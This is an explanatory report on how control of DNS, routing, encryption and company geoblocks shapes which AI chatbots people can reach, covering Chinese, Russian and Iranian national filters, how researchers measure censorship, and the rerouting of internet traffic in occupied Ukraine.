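# How control of internet infrastructure shapes which AI models people can use

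## How an AI service reaches its users and where it can be stopped

Most people use AI models over the internet instead of running their own copies. The models run on servers that their developers own or rent, often in another country. Whoever operates the networks between users and those servers can affect which models people use, and so can a government with power over those operators. An internet provider can cut the connection to a foreign chatbot, slow it until a domestic one looks better, or record who uses it and when. The AI company can also refuse a user's request after it arrives.

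Before ChatGPT can answer a question typed on a phone, the phone has to find an address for the service, send data across several networks to that address, agree on encryption with the server and pass the company's checks. Any of these steps can fail, and the failures look different, which helps in working out who caused them.

### Finding the address

To reach a site such as chatgpt.com, the phone must first find the numerical address for that name. It gets the address from the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many servers. The phone sends its query to a resolver, a server that looks up names for it. In most homes the internet provider runs the resolver, so the provider learns which site the subscriber wants, though not what they will type there.

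A government can order the provider to return no answer, an error or a false address. It can also install equipment on the network that forges answers to queries meant for another provider's resolver. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes how to observe this in China by sending a query to a Chinese address where no machine exists. A query for a permitted name gets no answer, but a query for a censored name gets one, which only equipment along the way can have sent.

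*Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) documents three results of a blocked DNS lookup: the address of a page that announces the block, a reply that the name does not exist, and an internal address that does not reach the service. Researchers find such blocks by comparing lookups inside a country with the correct answers, one of the methods that *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) reviews. Users can often get round the block by choosing a resolver abroad, and newer software encrypts the queries. For that reason, Hall and colleagues rate DNS interference a partial and rather poor method.

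### Crossing the networks

Once the phone has the address, it sends its data in packets, small units that each carry the sender's and destination's addresses. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, called autonomous systems, that exchange traffic with one another. Each is run by one operator, such as an internet provider. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and each chooses routes from its neighbours' announcements, without a central system directing traffic.

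The simplest way to interfere here is for a provider to set its equipment to discard packets for a given address. This works against every kind of traffic, and users have to go through a third machine to get around it. But Hall and colleagues put the limit at a few thousand addresses per router. Many large services also sit behind a content delivery network, a company whose servers take requests for many sites, so blocking one of its addresses can cut off sites that nobody meant to block.

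Changing route announcements can have wider effects. A government can carry out a shutdown, deliberately disconnecting a region or country from the internet or only from the parts of it outside the country, by making operators withdraw the announcements for their own addresses. An operator can also divert traffic by announcing a route to someone else's addresses. BGP handles a false announcement the same way whether it is accidental or deliberate. In 2018, nearly all Google services, and Google Cloud customers such as Spotify, lost more than an hour of service after traffic for several million Google addresses went to China Telecom instead.

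An operator at this level sees addresses, times and volumes, while the user sees only a page that never loads, just as if a cable had broken. Even an error message can mislead. On 18 November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, a content delivery network behind about a fifth of the world's websites, took ChatGPT offline and reportedly disrupted Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) put the downtime at about five and a half hours. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the failure to a change in database permissions and ruled out an attack. Yet two of the affected sites, the outage tracker Downdetector and the news site Axios, showed a banner asking visitors to "unblock" a Cloudflare address, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, although nobody had blocked it.

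### Opening an encrypted connection

Before the phone sends any of the user's text, it and the server agree on encryption keys using TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. After that, the operators of the networks between them cannot read the text. However, one address often serves many sites, so the phone's opening message has to specify which site it wants. It usually does so in an unencrypted field called Server Name Indication (SNI), which anyone on the path can read.

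Finding a forbidden name in traffic requires deep packet inspection, which examines the content and pattern of traffic as well as its address to decide whether to pass, slow or drop it. This costs much more than discarding packets by address. To keep traffic moving, censors often inspect a copy of it. When they find a forbidden name, they send forged "reset" packets to both ends, so each machine closes the connection as though the other had ended it, and the browser reports a reset. Other censors drop the packets, so the connection times out. Some also disrupt later connections between the same two machines for a while, including harmless ones.

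*TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a March 2026 internet standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes how a phone can encrypt the name of the site it is contacting and show an innocuous name instead. An observer then learns which provider handles the connection but not which of the provider's sites the user wants. According to the standard, this is not enough by itself, because DNS queries and server addresses can still reveal the site. A state can also block every connection that uses the technique. Hall and colleagues report that China did this to an earlier version in 2020 and accepted the loss of innocent connections.

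Encryption also makes it harder to impersonate a website. A network operator can send the phone to the wrong server, but that server lacks the certificate that proves it is chatgpt.com. The browser then shows a warning, unless a government has forced a certificate authority, one of the organizations that issue certificates, to issue a false one.

### The company's own check

The blocks described so far are network blocks, in which a state or internet provider interferes with the connection between user and service. If a request gets through, the company running the service decides whether to accept it. Refusing users from a particular country is called a company geoblock.

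The crudest test is the country of the user's IP address. As of mid-2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits China, Russia and Iran and includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions". OpenAI keeps a separate list for developers and does not publish a list of excluded places.

A virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server in another country, can defeat the address test, but other tests are harder to fool because a VPN doesn't change where a bank card comes from or who owns a firm. OpenAI blocks users whose payment method comes from outside its supported countries (*ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*). Anthropic, the maker of Claude, requires a phone number from a supported location and rejects internet-based numbers (*Verify your phone number*). For some uses it also asks for a government photo ID (*Identity verification on Claude*).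 It bars firms that are more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the firms operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025).

When a company refuses a user, the user gets a readable message over a working connection, which is the best way to tell a refusal from a network block. In OpenAI's *Error codes*, a guide for developers, code 403 with the words "Country, region, or territory not supported" marks a refusal by the company. An "APIConnectionError" means that the request never reached OpenAI's servers or could not set up a secure connection. A timeout doesn't show whether the network is blocked, because an overloaded server can also cause one.

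Companies also misjudge where people are. In the forum thread *Unsupported_country_region_territory error*, a developer complained that OpenAI refused requests from servers newly moved to California. A reply guessed that a location database still placed the servers' addresses abroad. One complaint is weak evidence, but OpenAI also warns that travellers may keep getting the error after they return from an unsupported country.

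### The answer on its way back

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most chatbots send the text in pieces as it is produced so that the user can start reading. Encryption hides what each piece contains, but not its timing or size. The encrypted piece is as long as the original plus a small constant.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that an internet provider could identify some conversations on a chosen topic from the size and timing of encrypted traffic alone. They sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, each many times, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They projected that, with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, the classifier could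 find 5 to 20% of the target conversations for 17 of the 28 models without any false alarms.

The projection extrapolates from a test set; nobody counted hits in a country's real traffic. The recordings also predate repairs that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI made in 2025, though those repairs are partial. When Microsoft padded the pieces of one model's answers with random text, the classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. McDonald and Bar Or still thought the remaining risk was probably no longer a practical one.

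An observer can also try to work out which model is answering. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges and trained a classifier that identified which of ten models was answering with 97.7% accuracy, and which of six kinds of prompt had been sent with 76.7% accuracy. They ran the models themselves, and all ten were fairly small and free to download. The classifier also chose from a known list, so the task would be much harder on a national network full of unknown apps.

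*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of AI use inside companies, notes that such methods require equipment on the network path and classifiers trained for each AI provider, and that they only ever give a probability. It adds that the traffic does not identify the user. This matters less for an internet provider, which knows which subscriber holds which address.

The user notices nothing of all this. Active interference at this stage does show, as an answer that crawls or breaks off halfway.

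### Blocking, substitution and surveillance

Governments want to use these points of control for blocking, substitution or surveillance. Blocking denies people access to a model, while substitution moves them to another one, usually domestic. Surveillance leaves the service running and records who uses it and, where possible, for what. These aims can conflict, because blocking a connection also ends the traffic a government could monitor.

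A network operator cannot easily swap one chatbot for another in secret, because the false server would fail the certificate check. It has to make the service frustrating to use or restrict the alternatives. Hall and colleagues describe slowdowns that make a service so unpleasant that people switch to another, perhaps one that is easier to monitor. Iran, for example, has throttled encrypted web traffic to push users towards unencrypted traffic. Zhang and Sastry (2025), in *Censorship Chokepoints*, expect milder reactions to such measures than to outright removal, since users may mistake a slow connection for an ordinary fault. An allow-list is harsher because it blocks every service not on the list, so a domestic chatbot on the list has no foreign competitor.

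To read users' conversations with an AI service, a government needs access to the user's phone or the company's servers, where the text is in readable form. Controlling the network between them is not enough. Data localization laws, which require companies to store or process users' data inside the country, put the servers within reach of local police and courts. A domestic model offers the same access without a dispute with a foreign company, so a government that wants to monitor users has a reason to favour replacing foreign models with domestic ones over simply blocking them.

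### What depends on the connection

A chatbot in a browser needs every step of the path to work for every message. So does a developer interface, through which a programmer's software sends requests to a model, but those requests come from the programmer's server. If that server is abroad, someone in a country that filters the internet can use a foreign model without contacting its maker's address. Relay services sell this kind of access, passing requests to models their customers cannot reach or pay for directly.

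A service offered through an app can also be blocked at the app store. Zhang and Sastry report that Chinese app stores carry only a few government-approved VPN apps, while a search for "VPN" in Russia turned up nearly 200 despite a ban. An installed app can stay on the phone after the store removes it, but it still has to reach the model over the network. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine, needs the network only for the download.

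Ordinary websites face most of the same filters, and people have long evaded blocks by copying a site to another address. Such a copy, called a mirror, takes moments to set up and works until the censor blocks it too. Mirrors work for articles because the copy has the same content as the original. A hosted model is harder to copy because it generates each answer on request and sends it over a live connection, and the company keeps the parameters that anyone else would need to produce those answers. People cut off from ChatGPT can look for another route to OpenAI's servers, but the company's own check applies whichever route they take. They also send far more personal information over that route than a newspaper's readers do, since a chatbot user may type out a medical history or a legal problem, while a reader reveals only a choice of article.

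*Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* found that China's national filter blocks ChatGPT, and OpenAI leaves China off its list of supported countries. Either side can block access alone, so people can use the service only if both allow it. A filter alone also can't move people to a domestic model, because someone has to build one they will accept. The evidence on how much a network's controller can decide alone begins with the web filters that governments built long before AI chatbots.

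## 1998–2021: national internet filters and the methods that measure them

China, Russia and Iran had each built a national filter before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and each put its controls in a different part of the network. China inspects traffic near its borders, while Russia inspects it inside the networks of its internet providers. Iran also filters traffic, but its government has moved enough services onto domestic servers that it can cut off the foreign internet without halting the country. Much of the difference comes from how many networks each government had to bring under control.

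### China's filter at the border

The Chinese government reportedly designed its filter, known abroad as the Great Firewall, in the late 1990s. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) describes it as centrally controlled inspection equipment spread across the autonomous systems at China's borders. The equipment that handles DNS lookups sits beside the traffic, so it can read passing packets and send extra ones but can't stop or change packets already on their way. To block a site, it has to get a false reply to the user before the true one arrives.

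Suppose someone in Shanghai uses a phone to look up a forbidden site through a resolver abroad. The query crosses the border unencrypted, and the filtering equipment detects the name and sends back a forged answer with a wrong address. The true answer comes from farther away, so the forged one usually arrives first and the phone accepts it. For some names, the equipment sends up to three forged answers. To counter this, Hoang and colleagues propose waiting until all the answers have arrived and discarding those with known false addresses.

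China's forged answers contain real addresses that belong to unrelated organizations, so the user gets an error from the wrong organization or no response at all. In many other countries, forged answers lead to a page announcing the block. Of the 1,781 false IPv4 addresses (the older, shorter type) that Hoang and colleagues collected from China's filter, 44% belonged to Facebook, and others to Twitter and Dropbox.

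The filter also reacts to queries that enter China from abroad. If the servers holding a site's official DNS record are in China, foreign lookups have to cross the filter, and resolvers abroad may store the filter's forged answer and pass it on. Hoang and colleagues found false records for 77,000 censored domains in public resolvers, including those of Google and Cloudflare. The Chinese government's own register of website licences worked normally inside China, but the filter could send visitors from abroad to a Facebook error page.

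A user who obtains the right address still has to get a connection past the filter. In 2006 Clayton, Murdoch and Watson studied China's filter, which cut off unencrypted web pages containing forbidden words by sending forged reset packets. *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) recounts that they got past the filter by ignoring the resets, since the real packets still went through. This was little use to most people, because the website had to ignore the resets too.

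As websites adopted encryption, the filter could no longer read the words on the page, but a forbidden name in the SNI field can trigger the same forged resets. *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit* (Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai) lists China among the countries with clear evidence of blocking by SNI or by the equivalent field in unencrypted web requests. Filtering by SNI is less precise than filtering by keyword, because the censor can only allow or block a whole site. It can't block a single article, nor could it block a single question to a chatbot.

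### Russia's boxes inside providers' networks

At first, Russia left filtering to internet providers. From November 2012 the government required them to block every site on an official register, but let each provider choose how. For *Decentralized Control* (2020), Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues obtained leaked copies of the register from Russian activists. The copy of 24 April 2019 held 132,798 domains and 324,695 IP addresses. The researchers tested these from 20 connections that activists provided inside Russia and, with remote tools, from more than a thousand other points. Home internet providers all blocked a large share of the list, but some forged DNS answers, some discarded packets by address and some used deep packet inspection. A circumvention tool that worked with one provider could therefore fail with another.

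This arrangement was cheap for the state, but it depended on thousands of private companies complying. A "sovereign internet" law, signed in May 2019, reduced that dependence by requiring providers to install inspection boxes that the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, supplies and controls directly. The boxes are called TSPU, from the Russian for "technical measures to combat threats". In the University of Michigan's *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019), the computer scientist Roya Ensafi put the price of the equipment at a few thousand dollars per piece. Ramesh and colleagues put the cost of the Great Firewall at hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because the first is for one box and the second is for a whole system. Several thousand boxes would cost tens of millions of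 dollars. Russia's system still looks cheaper, and it took much less time to build.

A TSPU box sits in the path of the traffic, so it can drop packets, alter them or slow them down. It also sits close to subscribers, so it can inspect traffic between two Russian machines as well as traffic leaving the country. Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, warn that this position makes the box better suited than a border filter to surveillance of particular people, though they did not observe such surveillance.

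Roskomnadzor first used the boxes publicly on 10 March 2021, when it announced that it was slowing Twitter for not removing content that the government considered illegal. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues began measuring within hours (*Throttling Twitter*, 2021). They recorded an unaffected connection loading a 383-kilobyte image from Twitter, then replayed the exchange between eight Russian connections and a server at their own university. None of the replayed traffic went to Twitter, but on seven of the eight connections it slowed to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second, a speed at which the image takes more than 20 seconds to load. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers inverted every bit of the recording, which made its contents unrecognizable.

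They then altered the recording piece by piece until they had isolated the trigger, a Twitter domain in the SNI field. When the box detected one of these domains, it dropped any packets above the speed limit. The first version of the rule matched every name that contained "t.co", Twitter's address for shortened links, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com. Roskomnadzor corrected this a little more than a day after the throttling began. The agency also said that only audio, video and images were affected, but the slowed domains included one that delivers code the Twitter site needs to work.

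Twitter later removed 91% of the content that Roskomnadzor had listed. The regulator lifted the throttling on landlines on 17 May but kept it on mobile networks. In the same weeks, the government also fined Twitter 8.9 million roubles and threatened to block it completely, so the removals do not prove that throttling works as a censorship technique, although Xue and colleagues treat them as proof. The episode does show that Roskomnadzor could put pressure on a foreign company without cutting off its Russian users or asking each provider to act.

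### Iran's domestic network

Iran sends its internet traffic through a centralized facility, according to *Borders and Gateways* (Leyba, Edwards and colleagues, 2019), so it needed no such law to reach scattered gateways. Its filter forges DNS answers as China's does, but with private addresses such as 10.10.34.34 that can't be reached over the public internet. The government has also slowed the country's whole internet during political unrest, a much cruder measure than Russia's throttling of one company.

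Cruder measures do more economic damage to the country that uses them. Disconnecting the internet is technically simple, but it also stops card payments, deliveries and office work. Ramesh and colleagues cite an estimate that disruptions totalling 236 days in ten sub-Saharan African countries cost at least $235 million. Iran's National Information Network lowers that cost by keeping connections between domestic users and domestic services inside the country. If a bank's servers, its customers and the DNS servers that list its address are all in Iran, the bank can keep working after the foreign links go down.

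In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, the authorities cut most Iranians off from the foreign internet for about a week while many domestic services stayed up. Amnesty International concluded in a 2020 investigation, which the Twitter study cites, that the authorities had deliberately shut down the internet while security forces were killing protesters.

A VPN can get round a filter that blocks a name or address, but not this kind of shutdown, because it needs a working route to its server abroad. The government also doesn't have to list the services it wants to stop, because every foreign service fails at once, including ones its censors don't know about. A domestic service can fail too if it relies on a foreign company for maps, logins or security checks.

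### Why the number of gateways matters

Leyba and colleagues tried to measure how easily a government could control its country's foreign traffic. They looked at border networks, meaning autonomous systems that connect directly to at least one network registered in another country. For each one they calculated the share of the country's international routes that pass through it:

chokepoint potential = international routes through the network ÷ all international routes of the country

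They then counted how many border networks, starting with the largest, it takes to cover more than 90% of a country's routes. The country's score is one divided by that number. If the largest network carries 60% of the routes and the second carries another 35%, two networks are enough and the score is 1/2. If it takes 20 networks, the score is 1/20.

In 2018, a single network in China could intercept more than 80% of the routes crossing the country's border, and two could intercept more than 90%. Russia's largest border network carried only about 10%, so Russia would have needed at least nine or so networks to reach 90%. Leyba and colleagues simulated these figures because nobody has a complete record of the routes traffic takes. They inferred the routes from the commercial relationships between networks, which operators do not always follow when they choose routes.

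*Mapping Local Internet Control*, an earlier study by Roberts and Larochelle, found a similar contrast using another method. It identified the smallest set of networks that connect 90% of a country's IP addresses. China had 4 such networks for 193 million addresses, while Russia had 36 for about 24 million.

A government can filter traffic at two large gateways by putting expensive equipment in a few places and having a small staff keep it up to date. If there are dozens of gateways, it has to buy more equipment, or make private companies do the filtering and then check that they have done it, and traffic can bypass the filter through any gateway it misses. Having few gateways also makes a shutdown easier, since fewer operators have to withdraw their routes.

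The two studies disagree on whether countries with fewer gateways censor more. In the newer study, Leyba and colleagues compared their scores with internet freedom ratings from Freedom House, an American advocacy group, and found that less free countries tended to have fewer gateways. There were large exceptions, since Estonia and Iceland have few gateways and a free internet, while Russia has many gateways and an unfree one. They make no claim about cause, which could run either way, because a government that censors heavily may also discourage new foreign connections. Roberts and Larochelle found no evidence that their measure predicted filtering. India had 4 points of control and South Korea 3, about the same as China.

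Russia's history suggests that the number of gateways into a country affects how a government controls the internet, and how hard that is, more than whether it tries. China could filter at the border, but Russia had too many gateways for that, so the state first passed laws and then installed its own equipment near subscribers. Leyba and colleagues point out that earlier research found some filtering in China's provincial networks as well as at the border.

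They also argue that China's heavy censorship of two domestic services, the social network Weibo and the messaging app WeChat, works only because the network filter keeps people from moving to Twitter and WhatsApp. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with their data on routes.

### How researchers detect a block

Governments rarely publish everything they block, so researchers make the same request from several places and compare the results. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) relies on volunteers who run a test program on their own connections. OONI's great advantage is that it tests the connections real subscribers use. The program looks up a site's address, tries to connect and requests the page. OONI marks the result as an anomaly if it differs from the result of a test on another network. Riedler and colleagues counted more than 27,000 domains in OONI's results.

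Censored Planet, started at the University of Michigan, tests for filtering from outside a country and needs no volunteers inside it. One of its tools queries DNS resolvers in many countries for a site's address and compares the answers with those of trusted resolvers. Another sends an ordinary web server inside the country a request for a site it doesn't host. The server should respond as it does to requests for any other site it doesn't host. If the connection breaks only when the request contains, for example, a banned newspaper's name, a machine on the route has probably reacted to that name. Censored Planet tests about 2,000 domains a week.

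GFWatch, which Hoang and colleagues built, tests DNS filtering in China on a far larger scale. A computer in the United States sent lookups to two computers in China that the researchers controlled. Neither offered DNS service, so any answer had to come from the filter. The two computers were in different autonomous systems, but lookups to both revealed the same censored domains, which supports the view that one central policy governs the filter. The computers in China then repeated the lookups in the other direction to confirm that the block also affected people inside the country. GFWatch tested each domain at least three times a day because packets get lost and the filter sometimes fails under heavy load.

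Between April and December 2020, GFWatch, a system that measures China's DNS censorship, tested 534 million domains and found 311,000 censored ones. Many were subdomains of the same site, and grouping them left about 139,000 separate entries. Only 1.3% of these were among the 100,000 most popular domains, so a study that tested only well-known sites would have missed nearly all of them.

About 41,000 of the censored domains seem to have been blocked by accident. The filter matched strings of text, so its rule against torproject.org, the home of the Tor anonymity software, also blocked mentorproject.org. The domain ccpcoronavirus.com appeared in GFWatch's lists in April, but the filter did not block it until July. Hoang and colleagues think this delay suggests that people as well as software maintain the blocklist.

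GFWatch tests only DNS and relies on the Chinese filter reacting to traffic in both directions. According to an article on GFWeb, a later system, published by the computing association USENIX, tests that cover a single protocol or depend on two-way blocking can miss significant parts of China's web filtering.

In Russia this is a serious problem, because TSPU boxes normally react only to connections that start inside the country. When the boxes blocked Google's app store, more than 70% of OONI's tests from within Russia showed anomalies, while tools such as Censored Planet could not detect the block. In their 2022 study, Xue and colleagues found a way to detect the boxes from outside without sending anything forbidden. When a sender splits a packet into fragments, a TSPU box holds them until the last one arrives and then forwards them. If there are more than 45, it discards them all. Other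 equipment has different limits, such as 64 for Linux and 24 for Cisco's network devices. The researchers therefore sent connection requests in 45 fragments and then in 46. If a machine answered the first and ignored the second, a TSPU box was probably in front of it.

On 26 April 2022 they listed 4,005,138 endpoints in Russia, each a combination of an address and an open port (a numbered entry point on a machine). About a quarter of them, 1,013,600 in 650 autonomous systems, showed the telltale limit. Only 0.7% of a million American machines did, so chance matches can't explain the Russian result. In more than two thirds of cases the box was within two network steps of the endpoint. The true coverage was probably higher, because the test misses boxes that see only outgoing traffic. It also misses boxes behind the equipment that providers use to share one address among many homes, which is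 where Roskomnadzor recommends installing them. The share of Russian users behind these boxes may differ from the share of endpoints, and nobody counted those users.

### What a failed connection leaves open

An OONI anomaly needs further checking because it can come from a state filter, parental controls, an office firewall, a fault or a refusal by the website. Riedler and colleagues found an anomaly for chatgpt.com on AS3320, Deutsche Telekom's network, but concluded after checking by hand that it was a false positive.

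Such errors add up in OONI's results. From September 2024 to February 2025, France and Brazil were among the three countries with the most anomalies, while Kazakhstan, which Freedom House rates "not free", came 25th. One likely reason is that some countries have more volunteers, who run more tests. To remove false positives, Riedler and colleagues repeated the tests from outside. Where the failure did not involve DNS, they sent the same domain name to a server in the volunteer's autonomous system and checked whether both tests failed. After these and other checks, Iran, Russia and China moved to the top and France fell to 13th.

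The United States stayed in the top ten, which Riedler and colleagues take as a sign that false positives remain. They judged their method partly by how well its ranking matched Freedom House's ratings, and a method tuned to match expectations will be slow to reveal unexpected censorship.

Retesting is often impossible. Of 32,217 DNS resolvers that appeared in the OONI data, Riedler and colleagues could reach only 1,112 from outside. The detailed accounts of how TSPU works are based on few connections, eight in the Twitter study and three in the 2022 study. The Twitter researchers also had 34,016 results showing large slowdowns on 401 Russian networks, collected by a website where people could check whether their Twitter was slow. These results show that the throttling was widespread, but not what share of Russians it affected, because people who suspect a slowdown are the most likely to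 run such a test. Recruiting more volunteers would put them at risk, since each one requests forbidden sites from a connection that the authorities can trace. Xue and colleagues decided against recruiting volunteers in 2022 for that reason.

Even a confirmed block may have been imposed by a country other than the one where it was observed. When Riedler and colleagues tested servers in Kyrgyzstan, requests for 3,695 domains returned Russia's national block page. In Tajikistan, requests for six domains did. This is most likely because some traffic to and from these countries crosses Russian networks, where Russian equipment intercepts it. A user in Kyrgyzstan could therefore lose access to a foreign service that the Kyrgyz government has never restricted.

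An AI service may also be unavailable in a country because the company itself refuses users there. Censored Planet's web test can rule out the company as the cause of blocking it detects, because it sends the company's name to an unrelated server and never contacts the company. That also means the test can't show whether the company would have accepted the user. Only a test that runs from inside the country and receives the company's reply can show that.

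### Differences between users, services and days

Two people in the same Russian city can get different results at the same moment. In the 2022 study, all three home connections were heavily censored, while rented servers in Russian data centres faced little or no censorship. A tester who rents a server in Moscow may therefore be able to reach a foreign chatbot that most households cannot. Software running in the data centre might also reach the same company's developer interface.

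Central control has removed some of the differences between providers. Xue and colleagues tested 10,000 domains that had entered the official register since January 2022. The TSPU boxes blocked the same 9,655 on all three home connections, while the DNS resolvers that two of the providers ran blocked only 1,302 and 3,943. On one provider, the boxes let through about 2% of connections that should have failed under certain rules, so a single successful test doesn't prove that a site is open.

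The official register is no longer a complete guide to what is blocked either, because Roskomnadzor used the boxes against sites that were not on it at the time, including Google's news service and the VPN company NordVPN. The blocking method also varied by domain. Most blocked connections ended in a reset, but for a few services the box let another five to eight packets through and then dropped everything, so the connection seemed to start and then failed. DNS lookups alone would not have revealed this kind of block on the sites that *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* later tested.

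Filtering can change quickly because the boxes need only a new rule. OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) dates the renewed throttling of Twitter to 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion. The limit was about 600 to 700 bytes per second, less than a twentieth of the speed allowed a year earlier. By 4 March, providers were blocking Twitter outright. Fast blocking also happens in democracies in peacetime. In Italy, copyright holders can use the communications regulator's Piracy Shield system to request that websites and addresses be blocked within 30 minutes, as Riedler and colleagues report.

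## 2014–2022: rerouting the internet in occupied Ukraine

Some users in Kyrgyzstan saw Russian block pages because their traffic crossed Russian networks on its way abroad. Much the same happened to whole regions of Ukraine after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Local networks that had connected to the rest of the world through Ukrainian companies began connecting through Russian ones, a change that didn't require altering any websites.

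A local internet provider rarely has its own links to other countries. It pays a larger network, its upstream, to carry its traffic and pass on its BGP announcements. To reroute this traffic, an occupier needs control of the provider or of the cables to its current upstream. If those cables stop working, the provider cannot sell service until it finds another upstream, and the occupier can offer one. The provider then announces its addresses through the new upstream, and within minutes networks elsewhere start sending traffic for those addresses through it.

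Subscribers keep the same provider and usually the same IP addresses, but their traffic now crosses the occupier's networks, where it can be filtered and intercepted. Russia's interception system is called SORM, and the government has long used it against dissenters, according to CyberScoop. The new route is genuine, unlike the one that took Google's traffic to China Telecom in 2018. The provider is announcing its own addresses through an upstream network it really uses, so software that looks for false announcements doesn't flag the change.

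### Crimea's three-year switch

Crimea's internet was rerouted slowly. In *The Internet in Crimea*, Fontugne, Ermoshina and Aben (2020) combined 45 interviews with BGP records from 2012 to 2018. They first had to work out which networks were Crimean, because the official country codes varied between Russia, Ukraine and "other" and changed over time. They identified 111 autonomous systems, many of them tiny. They scored each one's dependence on larger networks from 0 (the larger network is rarely on the route) to 1 (it is on every route).

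Before 2014, Crimean networks relied on much the same carriers as the rest of Ukraine. After the annexation, the Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, said on a visit to Crimea that "the transfer of important information by foreign companies is unacceptable". He meant Ukrainian companies, as Madory (2022) explains in *Rerouting of Kherson follows familiar gameplan*. In April 2014 Russia's state telecom company, Rostelecom, announced that it had finished a cable across the Kerch Strait. On 24 July its new local agent, Miranda-Media (AS201776), began carrying traffic for Crimean providers.

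In 2014, 55 of the 78 active Crimean networks depended heavily on Miranda-Media (a dependence score above 0.5) in at least one monthly snapshot. But from October, some customers of the main local providers were using Ukrainian carriers again. Operators told Fontugne and colleagues that the Russian route cost more and performed worse. Players of the online game World of Tanks were among the first to complain about the speed. Fontugne and colleagues think Russia could not have replaced everything at once without causing long outages and angering the population.

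In May 2017, Ukraine's president ordered a block on popular Russian sites, including the social network VK and the search engine Yandex. People in Crimea, which had been under Russian rule for three years, complained that they were seeing Ukrainian block pages. Their providers still bought some transit from Ukraine, so traffic that took that route was filtered too.

Ukraine reportedly stopped supplying internet connectivity to Crimea on 12 July 2017. A week later, two of the three main Crimean providers moved all their routes to Miranda-Media within hours of each other. A second Russian route opened in August, and traffic to Crimea then converged on two pairs of companies, Miranda-Media with Rostelecom and UMLC with Fiord. Fontugne and colleagues also scored the rest of Ukraine and Russia over the same years and found little change, so a general shift in the region's internet can't explain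 the change in Crimea.

### Donbas: armed seizures, then new routes

In 2014, Russian-backed separatists in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, proclaimed the Donetsk and Luhansk "people's republics". *Mapping the routes of the Internet for geopolitics* (Limonier, Douzet and colleagues, 2021) maps the BGP links of the region's networks. In September 2013, these networks were mixed in with others in eastern Ukraine, and none of the important ones depended on Russia.

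On 23 January 2017, armed men seized the Donetsk branch of the operator Vega Telecom. Its owner, Ukrtelecom, suspended service in the occupied areas a few weeks later, and in March the mobile operator Lifecell lost control of its network there. The separatists set up their own providers. From 2 August 2018, the available routes in and out of the region ran only through Russia, and Telematika, a company registered in the Russian city of Rostov-on-Don, became one of the main carriers.

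Telematika shared its postal address with a firm that hosted official websites of the Donetsk republic. Limonier and colleagues therefore suspect that people close to the separatist authorities arranged the change, but say they can't prove it. They are also cautious about how complete the change was, because public BGP records miss some links and Donbas networks kept many connections to Ukrainian ones.

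To illustrate the result, Limonier and colleagues traced data to Moscow from two cities on opposite sides of the front line. From Dnipro, in government-held territory, the data went west to Frankfurt and then to Russia, and the slowest router took 78 milliseconds to reply. From Donetsk it went straight to Rostov and on to Moscow, in 13 milliseconds. They acknowledge that one trace from each city proves little about the usual routes. They think most people in the Donbas noticed no difference when the routes changed.

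### Kherson, hop by hop

Russian forces took Kherson, a city of about 280,000 people, early in the 2022 invasion. Its internet providers kept using Ukrainian carriers for two months, until the city lost service at 16:12 UTC on 30 April. Ukraine's communications agency blamed broken fibre-optic lines and a loss of power to providers' equipment, according to *Russia reroutes internet in occupied Ukrainian territory through Russian telcos* (The Record, 2022).

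The first provider to return, at 16:02 UTC the next day, was Khersontelecom, also known as SkyNet. Tomé and Belson (2022), in *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine*, published the chains of networks in its BGP announcements, as Cloudflare had recorded them. From Kherson outwards, they ran as follows:

| Date of record | First network | Next networks on the route |
|---|---|---|
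| 28 April 2022 | Khersontelecom (AS47598) | AS12883, a Ukrainian carrier, then an exchange point in Amsterdam |
| 1 May 2022 | Khersontelecom (AS47598) | Miranda-Media (AS201776), Rostelecom (AS12389), then the international carrier Arelion (AS1299) |
| 4 May 2022 | Khersontelecom (AS47598) | Datagroup (AS3326), a Ukrainian carrier, then the American carrier Cogent (AS174) |

These announcements set the route for traffic heading towards Kherson. Cloudflare also had evidence of the route taken by traffic leaving the city, which could have been different. Cloudflare's data centres share the same addresses, so a user's request goes to whichever one is closest by network route. Before the outage, requests from Khersontelecom's subscribers arrived in Kyiv and Frankfurt. On 1 May they began arriving in Moscow, and at about 06:00 UTC on 4 May they moved back.

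If someone in Kherson opened a website that used Cloudflare on 28 April, the request went from their phone to Khersontelecom, then through a Ukrainian carrier to Cloudflare's machines in Kyiv or Frankfurt. On 2 May, the same request went from Khersontelecom to Miranda-Media in Crimea, then to Rostelecom, and reached Cloudflare in Moscow. Miranda-Media and Rostelecom could now see the site name in the SNI field, and could record the connection or drop it.

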